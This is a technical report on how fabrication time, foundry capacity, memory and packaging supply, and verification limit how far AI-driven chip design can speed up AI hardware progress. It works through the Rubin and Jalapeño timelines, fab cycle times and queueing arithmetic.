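# Hardware bottlenecks on AI-driven chip design: fabrication time, foundry dependence and the limits on an AI improving its own compute

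## How AI, chip design and chip supply feed back on one another

AI-driven chip design means using AI to do part of the work of designing computer chips, including the chips that AI runs on. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialized chips called AI accelerators. Better accelerators make more capable models possible, and those models can help engineers design even better accelerators. If AI came to do most of the work in this loop, AI progress might speed up a great deal. But a chip design is only a computer file. Factories have to turn the file into silicon, and other factories have to add memory and packaging. This takes months, in plants that take years to build. Those delays and capacity limits are the hardware bottlenecks.

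A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. The basic element of these circuits is the transistor, a microscopic switch that lets current through or blocks it. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across, then cut it into bare chips called dies. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A chip factory is called a fab, and a foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The most important foundry for AI is TSMC of Taiwan, which controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip production, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as N3 or N2, though the number no longer measures any single feature.

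### From specification to data center

Nvidia's Rubin, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that began to ship in volume in 2026, followed a typical design process. Nvidia owns no fabs. Its engineers set the requirements, describe the circuit's logic in an abstract model, and use specialized software to convert the model into a physical layout. A guide from freeCodeCamp names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as suppliers of that software. Google's engineers do the same kind of work for Google's own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, citing people who know the process, reports that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. It adds that Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after the first and the next two at intervals of 15 months, which is an imperfect guide to design time because projects may overlap. The foundry is involved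 from early in the design, when it supplies a process design kit containing the rules and data for one of its nodes, and the designers fit the chip to that node.

Design ends with tape-out, when the designer releases the finished file for manufacture. TSMC uses the file to make masks, which are patterned plates that transmit light, or reflect it for the finest layers, to print each layer of the chip. Masks for an advanced node often cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. A mistake found after tape-out almost certainly forces a respin, another manufacturing run with corrected masks, which adds months. Nvidia therefore simulates its designs on its own supercomputers before tape-out.

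In the fab, TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer. Its machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, expose the coating through the mask, and etch away whatever the developed coating leaves bare. They then repeat the cycle with another pattern, and the whole process takes hundreds of steps. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

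An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make it for Rubin. After the wafer is cut into dies and the dies pass a first test, TSMC joins the processor and memory on a shared base so that they work as one unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of the generation before Rubin, lists two GPU dies, each close to the largest a lithography machine can print at once, and eight SK Hynix memory stacks in one package. After packaging, the chip goes through final tests, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages.

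Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then assemble servers and racks. A Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. The comparable Blackwell system had 1.2 million parts, and Nvidia says more than 150 factories help make it. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other cloud companies install the racks in data centers.

The steps in making an AI chip happen far apart. TSMC's fab in Arizona produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, according to Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*. But every Blackwell die from Arizona crosses the Pacific for packaging, as Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, and nobody makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the United States.

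Rubin's dates show roughly how long this takes when it goes well. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) reported that six chips of the Rubin family had taped out by 22 August 2025. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that all six were back from the manufacturers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). Nvidia (2026) said the same day that Rubin was "in full production". That phrase seems to have referred to the chips rather than finished systems, because volume shipments of the rack began only in the third quarter, as Nvidia confirmed in November.

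Output then rose quickly. At the start of December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Rubin therefore took roughly a year to go from tape-out to volume shipment. Tom's Hardware says a complex chip usually takes nine to twelve months to enter production if it needs no respin, and a platform of several chips that must work together takes somewhat longer. Building the data center adds a further delay, usually about six months according to 박. Nvidia says it can cut this to as little as 14 days on a prepared site by delivering seven pre-assembled racks in a container.

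### Good's argument and the three loops

The idea of self-improving machines long predates this supply chain. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that could surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than they could. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

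That argument has no clock in it. It moves straight from a better design to a better machine, and how fast the explosion goes depends on how long that move takes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supplies rough times by splitting the process into three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI. The main delay is the training of a new leading model, about three months, and some improvements to models that already exist take much less.
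- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Fabs then have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of new chips, which takes "many months".
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more fabs, down to mining the raw materials. A new fab takes years.

Forethought, a research group, expects automation to reach the loops in that order, and attaches probabilities and physical limits to each. It concedes that the number three is somewhat arbitrary. The chip technology loop in particular covers work with very different delays. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an advance by ASML must first be built into a machine and installed in a fab. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, likewise says that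 chip design is probably where innovations could come into use fastest.

AI-driven chip design is therefore at the fast end of the chip technology loop, but even there "at once" refers only to when manufacture starts. Rubin still needed about a year after tape-out, despite going to an established foundry and having no publicly known respin. That figure is more definite than "many months", though it comes from a single product family.

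### Latency and throughput

The word "bottleneck" can refer to either of two limits, latency or throughput. Latency is the time between starting on a new design and having chips of that design running in a data center. Throughput is the number of chips the industry can make in a year. A change that improves latency may do nothing for throughput, though the two are easy to confuse because both make new hardware scarce.

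Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip output in 2025, although processor dies had the longer lead time. In its model, fabs make the dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Faster wafer processing would therefore have delivered 2025's accelerators sooner without delivering many more of them. The shares are estimates from revenue, chip specifications and analysts' reports, but moderate errors would not close the gap between 12% and 90%.

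A hypothetical example shows how faster design affects each limit. Suppose a company needs 12 months to design a chip and another 12 to get it from tape-out to volume shipment. Its suppliers can make one million chips a year, and they keep making the old chip until the new one, which does twice the work, is ready. Over three years they make two million old chips and one million new ones, which together do the work of four million old chips. Now suppose an AI cuts the design time to one month, or to zero.

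| Case | Months until the new chip ships | Chips made in three years | Computing power added (in old chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design takes 12 months | 24 | 3 million | 4.0 million |
| Design takes 1 month | 13 | 3 million | 4.9 million |
| Design takes no time | 12 | 3 million | 5.0 million |
| Design takes 12 months, suppliers make twice as many chips | 24 | 6 million | 8.0 million |

The AI designer nearly halves the latency but leaves throughput unchanged, so the whole gain in computing power comes from the better chip arriving earlier. Cutting design time further, from one month to zero, adds almost nothing. Doubling the suppliers' output adds far more, although the last row is based on the optimistic assumption that output could double on the first day.

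This result depends mostly on the assumed factor of two. An AI designer might produce a better chip as well as design it sooner. Interviewees in Forethought's research note guessed that a narrow AI designer thinking 100 times as fast as people might raise computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times over the following year. At the top of that range, the second row of the table would come to about 8.8 million, more than the doubled factories deliver with the weaker chip. Faster design can therefore matter a great deal when throughput is fixed, but only by improving what each chip can do.

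One turn of the feedback loop means designing a chip, making it, and training a better AI on it, which can then design the next chip. In the same example, with Forethought's figure of three months for training, a turn takes 27 months at the ordinary pace and 15 months if design takes no time, so instant design would make the loop 1.8 times as fast. Companies can release designs more often by starting a new one while the last is still in the fab, as Nvidia does to bring out a new generation every year, but an AI still can't use a chip until it has been made.

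The number of chips has also mattered more than their quality recently. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in computing power used to train AI models to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to better chips.

Supply can also change the design. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, with much less memory because of a worsening shortage of HBM. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) described a move from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight. An eight-high stack needs a third fewer memory chips, so the same supply would fill 50% more stacks. A designer who uses less of the scarcest part can therefore get more accelerators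 out of the same factories, which is the main exception to the rule that design doesn't affect throughput. Each accelerator then has less memory, and Li notes that buyers may have to rethink how many GPUs a large model needs.

### Where the delays come from

How much an AI could shorten these delays depends on what causes them. Some are physical, because a wafer has to go through its steps in order, and depositing or etching a layer takes time however good the design is. Better knowledge could shorten or remove delays that come from engineering problems, such as a bug that forces a respin or a poor yield on a new process.

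The remaining constraints are supply contracts and companies' caution about faulty designs. Under an agreement that Nvidia announced in November 2026, the Taiwanese firm Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus makes substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the added capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. Other designers cannot use that capacity, however good their chips are. Caution also delays tape-out, since a company more willing to risk losing tens of millions of dollars on faulty masks could simulate less and release its design earlier.

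A more capable AI could work on the engineering delays directly. Reducing a physical delay requires a different process, which someone has to develop and install. Other delays arise because companies have promised their capacity to someone else or do not want to take the risk, and a contract can be changed only if the other party agrees. Most stages mix these causes, so the share of the delay due to each has to be assessed stage by stage, though it is often hard to tell from outside.

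## Chip design by AI: what it does and how much design time it saves

A leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design, even with hundreds of engineers, and costs well over $400 million to bring to market. These estimates come from *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report by the start-up Verkor on its own design agent. An agent is an AI system that runs software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Nearly all design work happens on computers, so AI can take it over more easily than work in a fab. But AI speeds up some stages of design much more than others.

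| Stage | What AI now does | What checks the result | Usual time for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (choosing the main parts and their sizes) | Proposes configurations | Performance simulators | Months |
| Register-transfer code (describing the circuit as text) | Writes and repairs code | Compilers and test programs | Months, alongside verification |
| Verification (looking for errors in the code) | Writes tests and traces failures | Reference models, formal proofs and engineers | More than half of the design cycle |
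| Synthesis (turning the code into logic gates) | Adjusts settings and rewrites slow code | Timing reports and equivalence checks | Hours to days per run, with many runs |
| Placement and routing (positioning and wiring the gates) | Positions large blocks and operates the layout software | Reports on timing, crowding and layout rules | Weeks to months |
| Sign-off (the last checks before tape-out) | Repairs reported violations | Checking software and engineers' approval | Weeks |

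The times are approximate and vary a lot between chips. Adding them up doesn't give the total time, because stages overlap and engineers often have to return to an earlier stage to fix a problem.

### Architecture

Architects choose how many computing units a chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between the parts. They compare the options in a simulator that estimates speed and energy use. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for good accelerators made of several small dies. Evaluating one design takes tens of minutes on a powerful server, so a search can cover only a few dozen designs.

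In an example with 324 possible designs, a standard statistical method needed 86 evaluations to find the best one, and the language model needed five. The statistical method received only a final score for each design. When it combined a lot of computing power with too little memory, the bad score didn't show which choice was the problem. The language model could read the simulator's detailed report, and it chose a larger memory to go with the computing power.

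At half an hour per evaluation, that search would take two and a half hours instead of 43. The saving is useful but small for a stage that lasts months. Architects also have to guess which AI models the chip will run when it ships a year or more later, and a faster search doesn't help much with that.

### Writing the circuit as code

Engineers next write register-transfer code, which specifies how data move between a chip's storage elements at each tick of its clock. Language models already write this code well for small circuits. The best systems solve more than 95% of the problems in two standard benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, according to *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026). EDA, or electronic design automation, is the industry's name for chip design software.

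However, a benchmark usually counts a circuit as correct if it passes a set of tests. Youngman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.2% of the circuits that passed their tests failed formal equivalence checking, a mathematical comparison with a trusted version. In another study, even the correct circuits took up 11% to 38% more area than human-optimized ones.

The same review cites complete failure on designs longer than about 3,500 lines, but that limit is probably out of date. Krishna and colleagues report no particular trouble with millions of lines of code, although they give no success rate and say experienced architects still have to direct the agent.

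AI can also improve code that people have already written. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that removing them was safe, and the company planned to include the change in a coming TPU. Google also reported that its synthesis software had independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

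A higher-level description of the circuit may help agents more. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, UCLA, 2026) compared two ways of working on 11 tasks from AI, robotics and matrix arithmetic. In one, an agent wrote register-transfer code directly. In the other, it wrote a C++ program, a compiler translated that into register-transfer code, and the agent refined the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol each had up to five rounds of at most an hour. The researchers checked every circuit with hidden tests and fitted it to an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture.

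Circuits compiled from higher-level code ran 2.6 times as fast (geometric mean) as those the agent wrote directly. The gain came from the compiler, which contains decades of engineers' knowledge about how to build parallel circuits. The agent could use that knowledge without having to reproduce it. For example, in one task it added two short instructions to its C++ program, and the compiler produced a circuit with 256 parallel paths. When the agent wrote the code directly, it built only 32 paths for one step and eight for another.

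The 2.6 figure refers to the speed of the finished circuits, so it doesn't directly measure how long design takes. It comes from 13 pairs of model and task, covering eight of the 11 tasks, with one run each. In the 256-path example, the faster circuit also used about 22 times as many of the FPGA's basic logic elements. Designers might not accept that trade on an AI accelerator, where area is scarce.

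### Why verification is the hard part

A silicon bug that software can't work around may mean a respin, so design teams use verification to try to find every serious error before tape-out. Krishna and colleagues report that common estimates put verification at more than half of total spending, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60% of the design cycle. Wilson Research Group surveys for Siemens have found that chip projects have about as many verification engineers as designers, and that the designers spend close to half their time on verification. Those surveys cover chips of all kinds, and verification's share of staff time could be higher for a leading AI chip.

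Checking a chip design takes so much work partly because engineers can't test every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. Engineers can prove mathematically that an adder is correct, but such proofs are much harder for a whole processor, whose behavior also depends on what it has done before. For most of a large chip, they have to choose which cases to simulate, and they miss bugs that appear only in cases they didn't think of.

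Engineers also have to define what "correct" means, which they do by writing test programs and assertions. An assertion is a precise statement that must always hold, such as "every request gets a reply within ten clock ticks". If an AI writes both the circuit and its tests, it could misread the specification and make the same mistake in both, and the faulty circuit would pass.

Agents are still weak at writing these checks. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had their agent write assertions for 83 real circuit designs, using the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Formal checking proved 57.8% of the assertions and found counterexamples to 33.3%. The assertions caught only 18.3% of the errors that the researchers planted in the designs, up from 10.2% when the model worked without the agent's tools and feedback. The strongest closed models might do better.

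Agents are much better at tracing a failure when they have something reliable to compare with. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, designed a processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set, and ran test programs on both its design and Spike, an established RISC-V simulator. In one test, the processor wrote to register 5 where Spike wrote to register 2. The agent traced the signals back and found that, after a jump, the processor was still executing an instruction it should have discarded.

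This may be one reason RISC-V processors are so common in demonstrations of AI chip design. Their behavior is publicly specified, and good reference simulators exist. For a new accelerator, engineers have to write the reference model themselves, and it can contain errors too.

Verification therefore limits how much time AI can save elsewhere. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and verification accounts for 60% of that. If AI did all the other work instantly, verification would still take 14.4 months, making design only 1.7 times as fast. Verkor predicts that teams using its agent will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, a sixfold speedup. To achieve that in this example, verification would have to become at least 3.6 times as fast, even if everything else took no time. The calculation is crude because verification overlaps with other work, but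 it suggests that faster code writing alone won't cut design time to a few months.

### From code to layout

Synthesis software turns register-transfer code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Engineers automated this step decades ago, so an agent mostly chooses settings, reads reports and changes the code where signals arrive too late. In one case Design Conductor treated the code like ordinary software, on the assumption that fewer lines of dependent code would make a faster circuit. The timing reports showed the error, and the agent corrected it, but this took extra time and computing.

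Layout software then places the gates and routes the wires between them. *OpenLayout* (2026) describes five agents that operate a commercial layout program, one each for planning, running commands, reading reports, debugging and optimization. They repeat these steps until the layout meets its timing targets and breaks no layout rules. Agents can also try many settings at once. In *NL2GDS* (2026), Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues ran 100 layouts of a small multiplier in parallel and cut the average time per layout from 132 seconds to 37.5. That gain came from using more processors, so a human team with the same computers could have had it too.

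Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed AI system for this stage. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021). It places the large components of a circuit block, mostly memories, one at a time on a grid. Other software then adds the small cells, and the system receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. Over many attempts it learns which placements score well, and practice on earlier blocks helps it place new ones. Google reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those its engineers took months to produce.

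Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's result. They rebuilt the parts missing from Google's public code and found that an older optimization method and a commercial program generally did better (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). In 2024 Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, argued that Google's paper had left out data and comparisons needed to support its claims.

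Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on earlier chip blocks, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of TPU. *Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, investigated the complaints and let the paper stand with an addendum.

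Those TPUs work, so the method is good enough for production. Its advantage over the best conventional software is less certain, because Google's strongest evidence comes from private designs that outsiders can't test. The six hours cover only one step in designing one block, and routing, timing repairs and sign-off still follow.

Nvidia has reported a clearer saving on a narrower task. Each new process node needs a new library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build larger ones. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that converting the library used to take about ten people most of a year. He said an AI system could convert about 92% of the cells in a few days on a couple of GPUs, and people finished the rest. These are also the company's own figures, but they compare the same job done with and without AI.

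In the final checks, called sign-off, conventional software verifies that signals arrive on time across a range of temperatures and voltages, that the layout obeys the foundry's rules and that it matches the netlist. An agent can fix the errors the software reports, but it shouldn't judge its own work. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), an experiment on analog circuits, a supervising agent independently checked every file the design agents delivered.

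### From specification to silicon

Several agents went through all of these stages in 2026. Design Conductor started from a 219-word specification and produced a complete RISC-V processor layout in 12 hours without human help. The processor reached 1.48 GHz in the timing analysis, short of the specified 1.6 GHz, and performed roughly like a budget Intel laptop chip from 2011. Without its memory caches, it covers about 0.003 square millimeters. A die the size of one of Nvidia's, at around 800 square millimeters, could fit more than 250,000 of them.

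ChipOmni went further by adding memory and input and output circuits to its processor. The agent fixed 12 recorded problems over 16 sessions, and the finished layout of about 224,000 cells passed physical sign-off. Its target clock speed was only 25 MHz. Wang and colleagues have not yet had the chip made, and Verkor had not had its processor made either when Tom's Hardware covered it. According to the article, the computing needed grows faster than the complexity of the design, which would make large chips disproportionately expensive to design this way.

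Start-ups have made bolder claims. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that two people had written the specification for an AI accelerator called Redwood and that its AI had designed and fully verified the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs real AI models on an FPGA, which is better evidence than a simulation but can't confirm the speed, power use or manufacturability of a custom chip. Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that another start-up's AI-designed processor, Frostbite, achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler processor. That figure comes from tests before manufacture, and it falls to 3.83 on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned.

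The strongest example in a manufactured chip is Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run trained AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that early samples were running AI models at the intended speed and power. In November, OpenAI reported that its models had optimized circuits in the chip. AI has therefore helped to improve the hardware that will run later AI, although people directed the work.

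The nine-month figure is less impressive if the design work is counted from an earlier start. ServeTheHome (2026) reported that a timeline OpenAI presented at a conference puts the architecture concept in late 2024 and tape-out in late 2025, about a year later. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024, which makes the total about a year and a half. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and the close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, and says that AI accelerated only "parts of the design and optimization process".

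Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has estimated more specifically that the models shortened the schedule by weeks, according to Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. The article reports that experts had expected many of the improvements the models found, but about twenty would have taken people another month. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) adds that engineers had already optimized the components before the models worked on them. If the saving was about a month, AI cut a ten-month project to nine months, or by 10%. The saving may be larger, since OpenAI says AI also shortened measurement and verification cycles, but the company has not published a breakdown.

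The companies that sell design software promise more. In September 2026, Synopsys announced GPT-Synopsys, a model it is developing with OpenAI to carry out design tasks with Synopsys's software (Synopsys, 2026). *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026) reports that the model aims to cut weeks or even months from the design process. Some chip companies were testing it early, but the time saving is still a target. Cadence claims "Level 5 autonomy" for its ChipStack agent (Electronic Specifier, *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*). The label has no agreed meaning, and the scale of design autonomy that Zang and colleagues propose stops at level 4.

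Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after leaving Google, wants to use AI to design better chips and use those chips to build better AI. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announces the release of a general-purpose version of the model behind the company's design platform. The model's headline result is about 80.5% on TerminalBench, which tests general computer and coding tasks, so the score is at best indirect evidence about chip design.

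Based on these reports, AI appears to save a lot of time on narrow design tasks and perhaps a month or so on a whole commercial accelerator. The one-month estimate is weaker because it comes from a single chip that taped out in 2025, and the models available to designers have improved a great deal since then.

### Foundry rules, private data and slow simulation

Better models won't remove every obstacle at this stage. Foundries give the process design kit for an advanced node only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so public demonstrations have to use other kits. Design Conductor used ASAP7, an academic kit for an imitation 7-nanometer process that no fab runs, and Eland and colleagues used an open kit for a 130-nanometer process, a technology more than 20 years old. An agent that has mastered either kit would still have to meet the design rules of TSMC's N3 or N2, which it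 can't work out from public information.

The best training material is private as well. Code for hardware makes up less than 0.1% of public code, according to Youngman and colleagues, and companies keep records of their advanced designs to themselves. OpenAI's agreement with Synopsys gets around part of this problem. 林 reports that OpenAI will pay Synopsys a subscription to train on the use of its tools and that the two will share revenue from the model. But they have promised not to train on customers' data, which would include many of the designs a model could learn most from. Better access depends on what companies agree to, however capable the AI is.

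Simulation is slow for more technical reasons. In the UCLA study, neither model could improve one of the circuits. Ding and colleagues suggest that this was because each simulation ran close to the 75-minute limit, which left little time to try alternatives. A more capable agent can choose its experiments better, as in the search that used five evaluations instead of 86, and quick estimates can eliminate bad designs before a full simulation. More computers help when the tests are independent, but they help much less with one long test in which every clock cycle depends on the one before.

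Simulators also depend on fabs. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (Li, 2026), a position paper from the start-up Nova Silicon, explains that physical equations alone can't fully predict how a manufactured circuit will behave. Materials vary, contacts between layers add resistance, and heat changes how transistors behave. Engineers must measure these effects on real devices and test chips, then adjust the simulator to match. So for a new process node, a fab must run wafers before designers can fully trust their simulations.

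## From finished design to working chips: masks, wafers and test

After tape-out, a design is turned into masks, then wafers, then packaged chips. Fabrication and packaging at TSMC take about four to six months, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Most of that time passes in the fab, where wafers spend longer waiting for machines than being processed. Testing the first chips, fixing them and increasing output can then take longer than fabrication.

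### Making the masks

Many shapes in the design file are smaller than the wavelength of the light that will print them, so their edges would blur if the mask copied them exactly. Software distorts the shapes to compensate, and a machine draws the distorted shapes on the mask with electron beams. Other machines then inspect the mask and repair its defects.

Most published figures for mask turnaround time come from surveys by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reported in 2017 that a mask took an average of 7.3 days to make and ship for a 28-nanometer chip, and 12.8 days for a 16- or 20-nanometer one. The time fell to 8.7 days at 14 nanometers, perhaps because mask makers had gained experience with layers that need more than one mask. For the most critical masks at 7 to 10 nanometers, it was close to 12 days, according to Semiconductor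 Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017).

EUV masks probably take longer to make. In TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth* (2022), 70% of the industry specialists surveyed expected that in 2024 they would still take longer than the most advanced conventional masks. Two weeks is therefore a fair guess for a difficult mask, though it is based on measurements that are almost ten years old.

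Drawing the pattern is the main reason masks take so long. Older machines needed about 30 hours for one mask, and a machine with 262,144 electron beams cut that to 10. If a 3-nanometer chip needs about 70 masks, one such machine would take 29 days to draw them all, and four would take about a week. The fab prints the layers in order over several months, so it doesn't need every mask on the first day, and mask making may delay the first wafer by only about two weeks. Even so, specialists ranked mask writing as the top investment priority at the leading edge for 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*.

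### Building the circuits layer by layer

The fab makes the transistors first, then adds layers of metal wiring to connect them. For each layer it repeats the cycle of depositing, printing and etching, along with cleaning, heating and measuring. A 3-nanometer chip probably has about 70 printed layers. TSMC prints the finest layers with EUV light and the rest with older machines.

Published counts of the EUV layers in TSMC's N3 process range from about 20 to 35. In October 2021, a year before volume production, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* estimated 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, counted about 25 layers in the original version, N3B, and 19 in the simplified N3E.

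Two other sources support the lower count for N3B. A slide in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024) shows N3 with nearly 1.9 times as many EUV masks as N5, the previous node. *TSMC Roadmap Update* (Shilov, 2021) lists 14 EUV layers for N5, which would give N3 about 26. The 2021 estimate was probably too high, and most of the remaining spread comes from the two versions of the process.

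Counts of process steps differ even more. Shilov expected N3 to need well over 1,000, while Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* mentions some 5,000 for modern fabs. Processes have become more complex since 2021, but the gap is probably due mostly to how steps are counted. One visit to a machine can count as one step or several, depending on whether each operation inside it is counted separately.

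Fabs therefore compare their speed in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and that the best took 0.8. EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, compared several estimates and settled on 1 to 2 days, probably toward the upper end. At 1 to 2 days per layer, a chip with 70 layers takes 70 to 140 days.

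Estimates for whole wafers agree fairly well with this. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, put the average cycle time at 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes (quoted by EmbeddedRelated). *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2-nanometer chips. SemiAnalysis put N5 at about three months and N3 at considerably more. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2021 that N3 would enter mass production in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because the wafers would take so long to finish. Four months is a reasonable working figure for the nodes that AI accelerators now use.

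Cycle times have grown because chips need more layers. Semiconductor Engineering put the cycle time at roughly 40 days for a 28-nanometer chip and 80 to 85 days for a 7-nanometer one. Machines also became faster, but not enough to offset the added layers.

A simpler process can reverse some of this growth. When features are too fine for a single exposure, a fab has to split one layer between two or more masks and repeat the printing and etching for each. An ASML manager estimated in 2017 that EUV would remove enough of these repeats to save at least a month at 7 nanometers. ASML sells the machines, so it had a reason to be optimistic, but Patel and Ahmad quote TSMC as later saying that N3E reduces cycle time because three layers that each needed two EUV exposures now need one.

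### Why wafers spend most of their time waiting

Wafers travel through a fab in lots, usually of 25. A lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer, but Leachman pointed out that a full lot can spend 45 minutes there, since no wafer leaves until all 25 are done. The lot then joins the queue for the next machine. It returns to the same types of machine dozens of times, and each time it may have to wait behind other lots or for a machine to return to service. According to Semiconductor Engineering, these waits contribute more to cycle time than anything else.

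A general result called Little's law connects the waiting to a fab's output:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

For example, a fab that holds 12,000 lots and finishes 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. The same law gives a rough count of TSMC's unfinished wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reported that the company could reach 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026. If each takes four months, about 720,000 would be in progress at any time. Cutting the cycle time to two months would halve that number and get each chip to its buyer two months sooner, but TSMC would still finish 180,000 wafers a month.

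Cycle time also depends heavily on how full the fab is. In the simplest model, one tool handles one lot at a time. Lots arrive at random, and the tool is busy for a fraction *u* of the time. Processing times also vary at random, and their average is the service time, *S*.

A new lot waits for the lots already at the tool and then goes through it. If there are *L* lots there on average, its total time is *W* = *S* × (*L* + 1). The tool finishes *u*/*S* lots per hour, so by Little's law *L* = *uW*/*S*. Putting that into the first equation gives *W* = *S* + *uW*, and therefore:

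*W* = *S* / (1 − *u*)

| Share of time the tool is busy | Average total time, in service times | Output compared with a tool busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 53% |
| 80% | 5 | 84% |
| 90% | 10 | 95% |
| 95% | 20 | 100% |
| 99% | 100 | 104% |

A wafer lot spends five service times at a tool that is busy 80% of the time, four of them waiting. At 95%, it spends 20. Lowering utilization from 95% to 80% would move lots through the tool four times as fast but reduce output by 16%.

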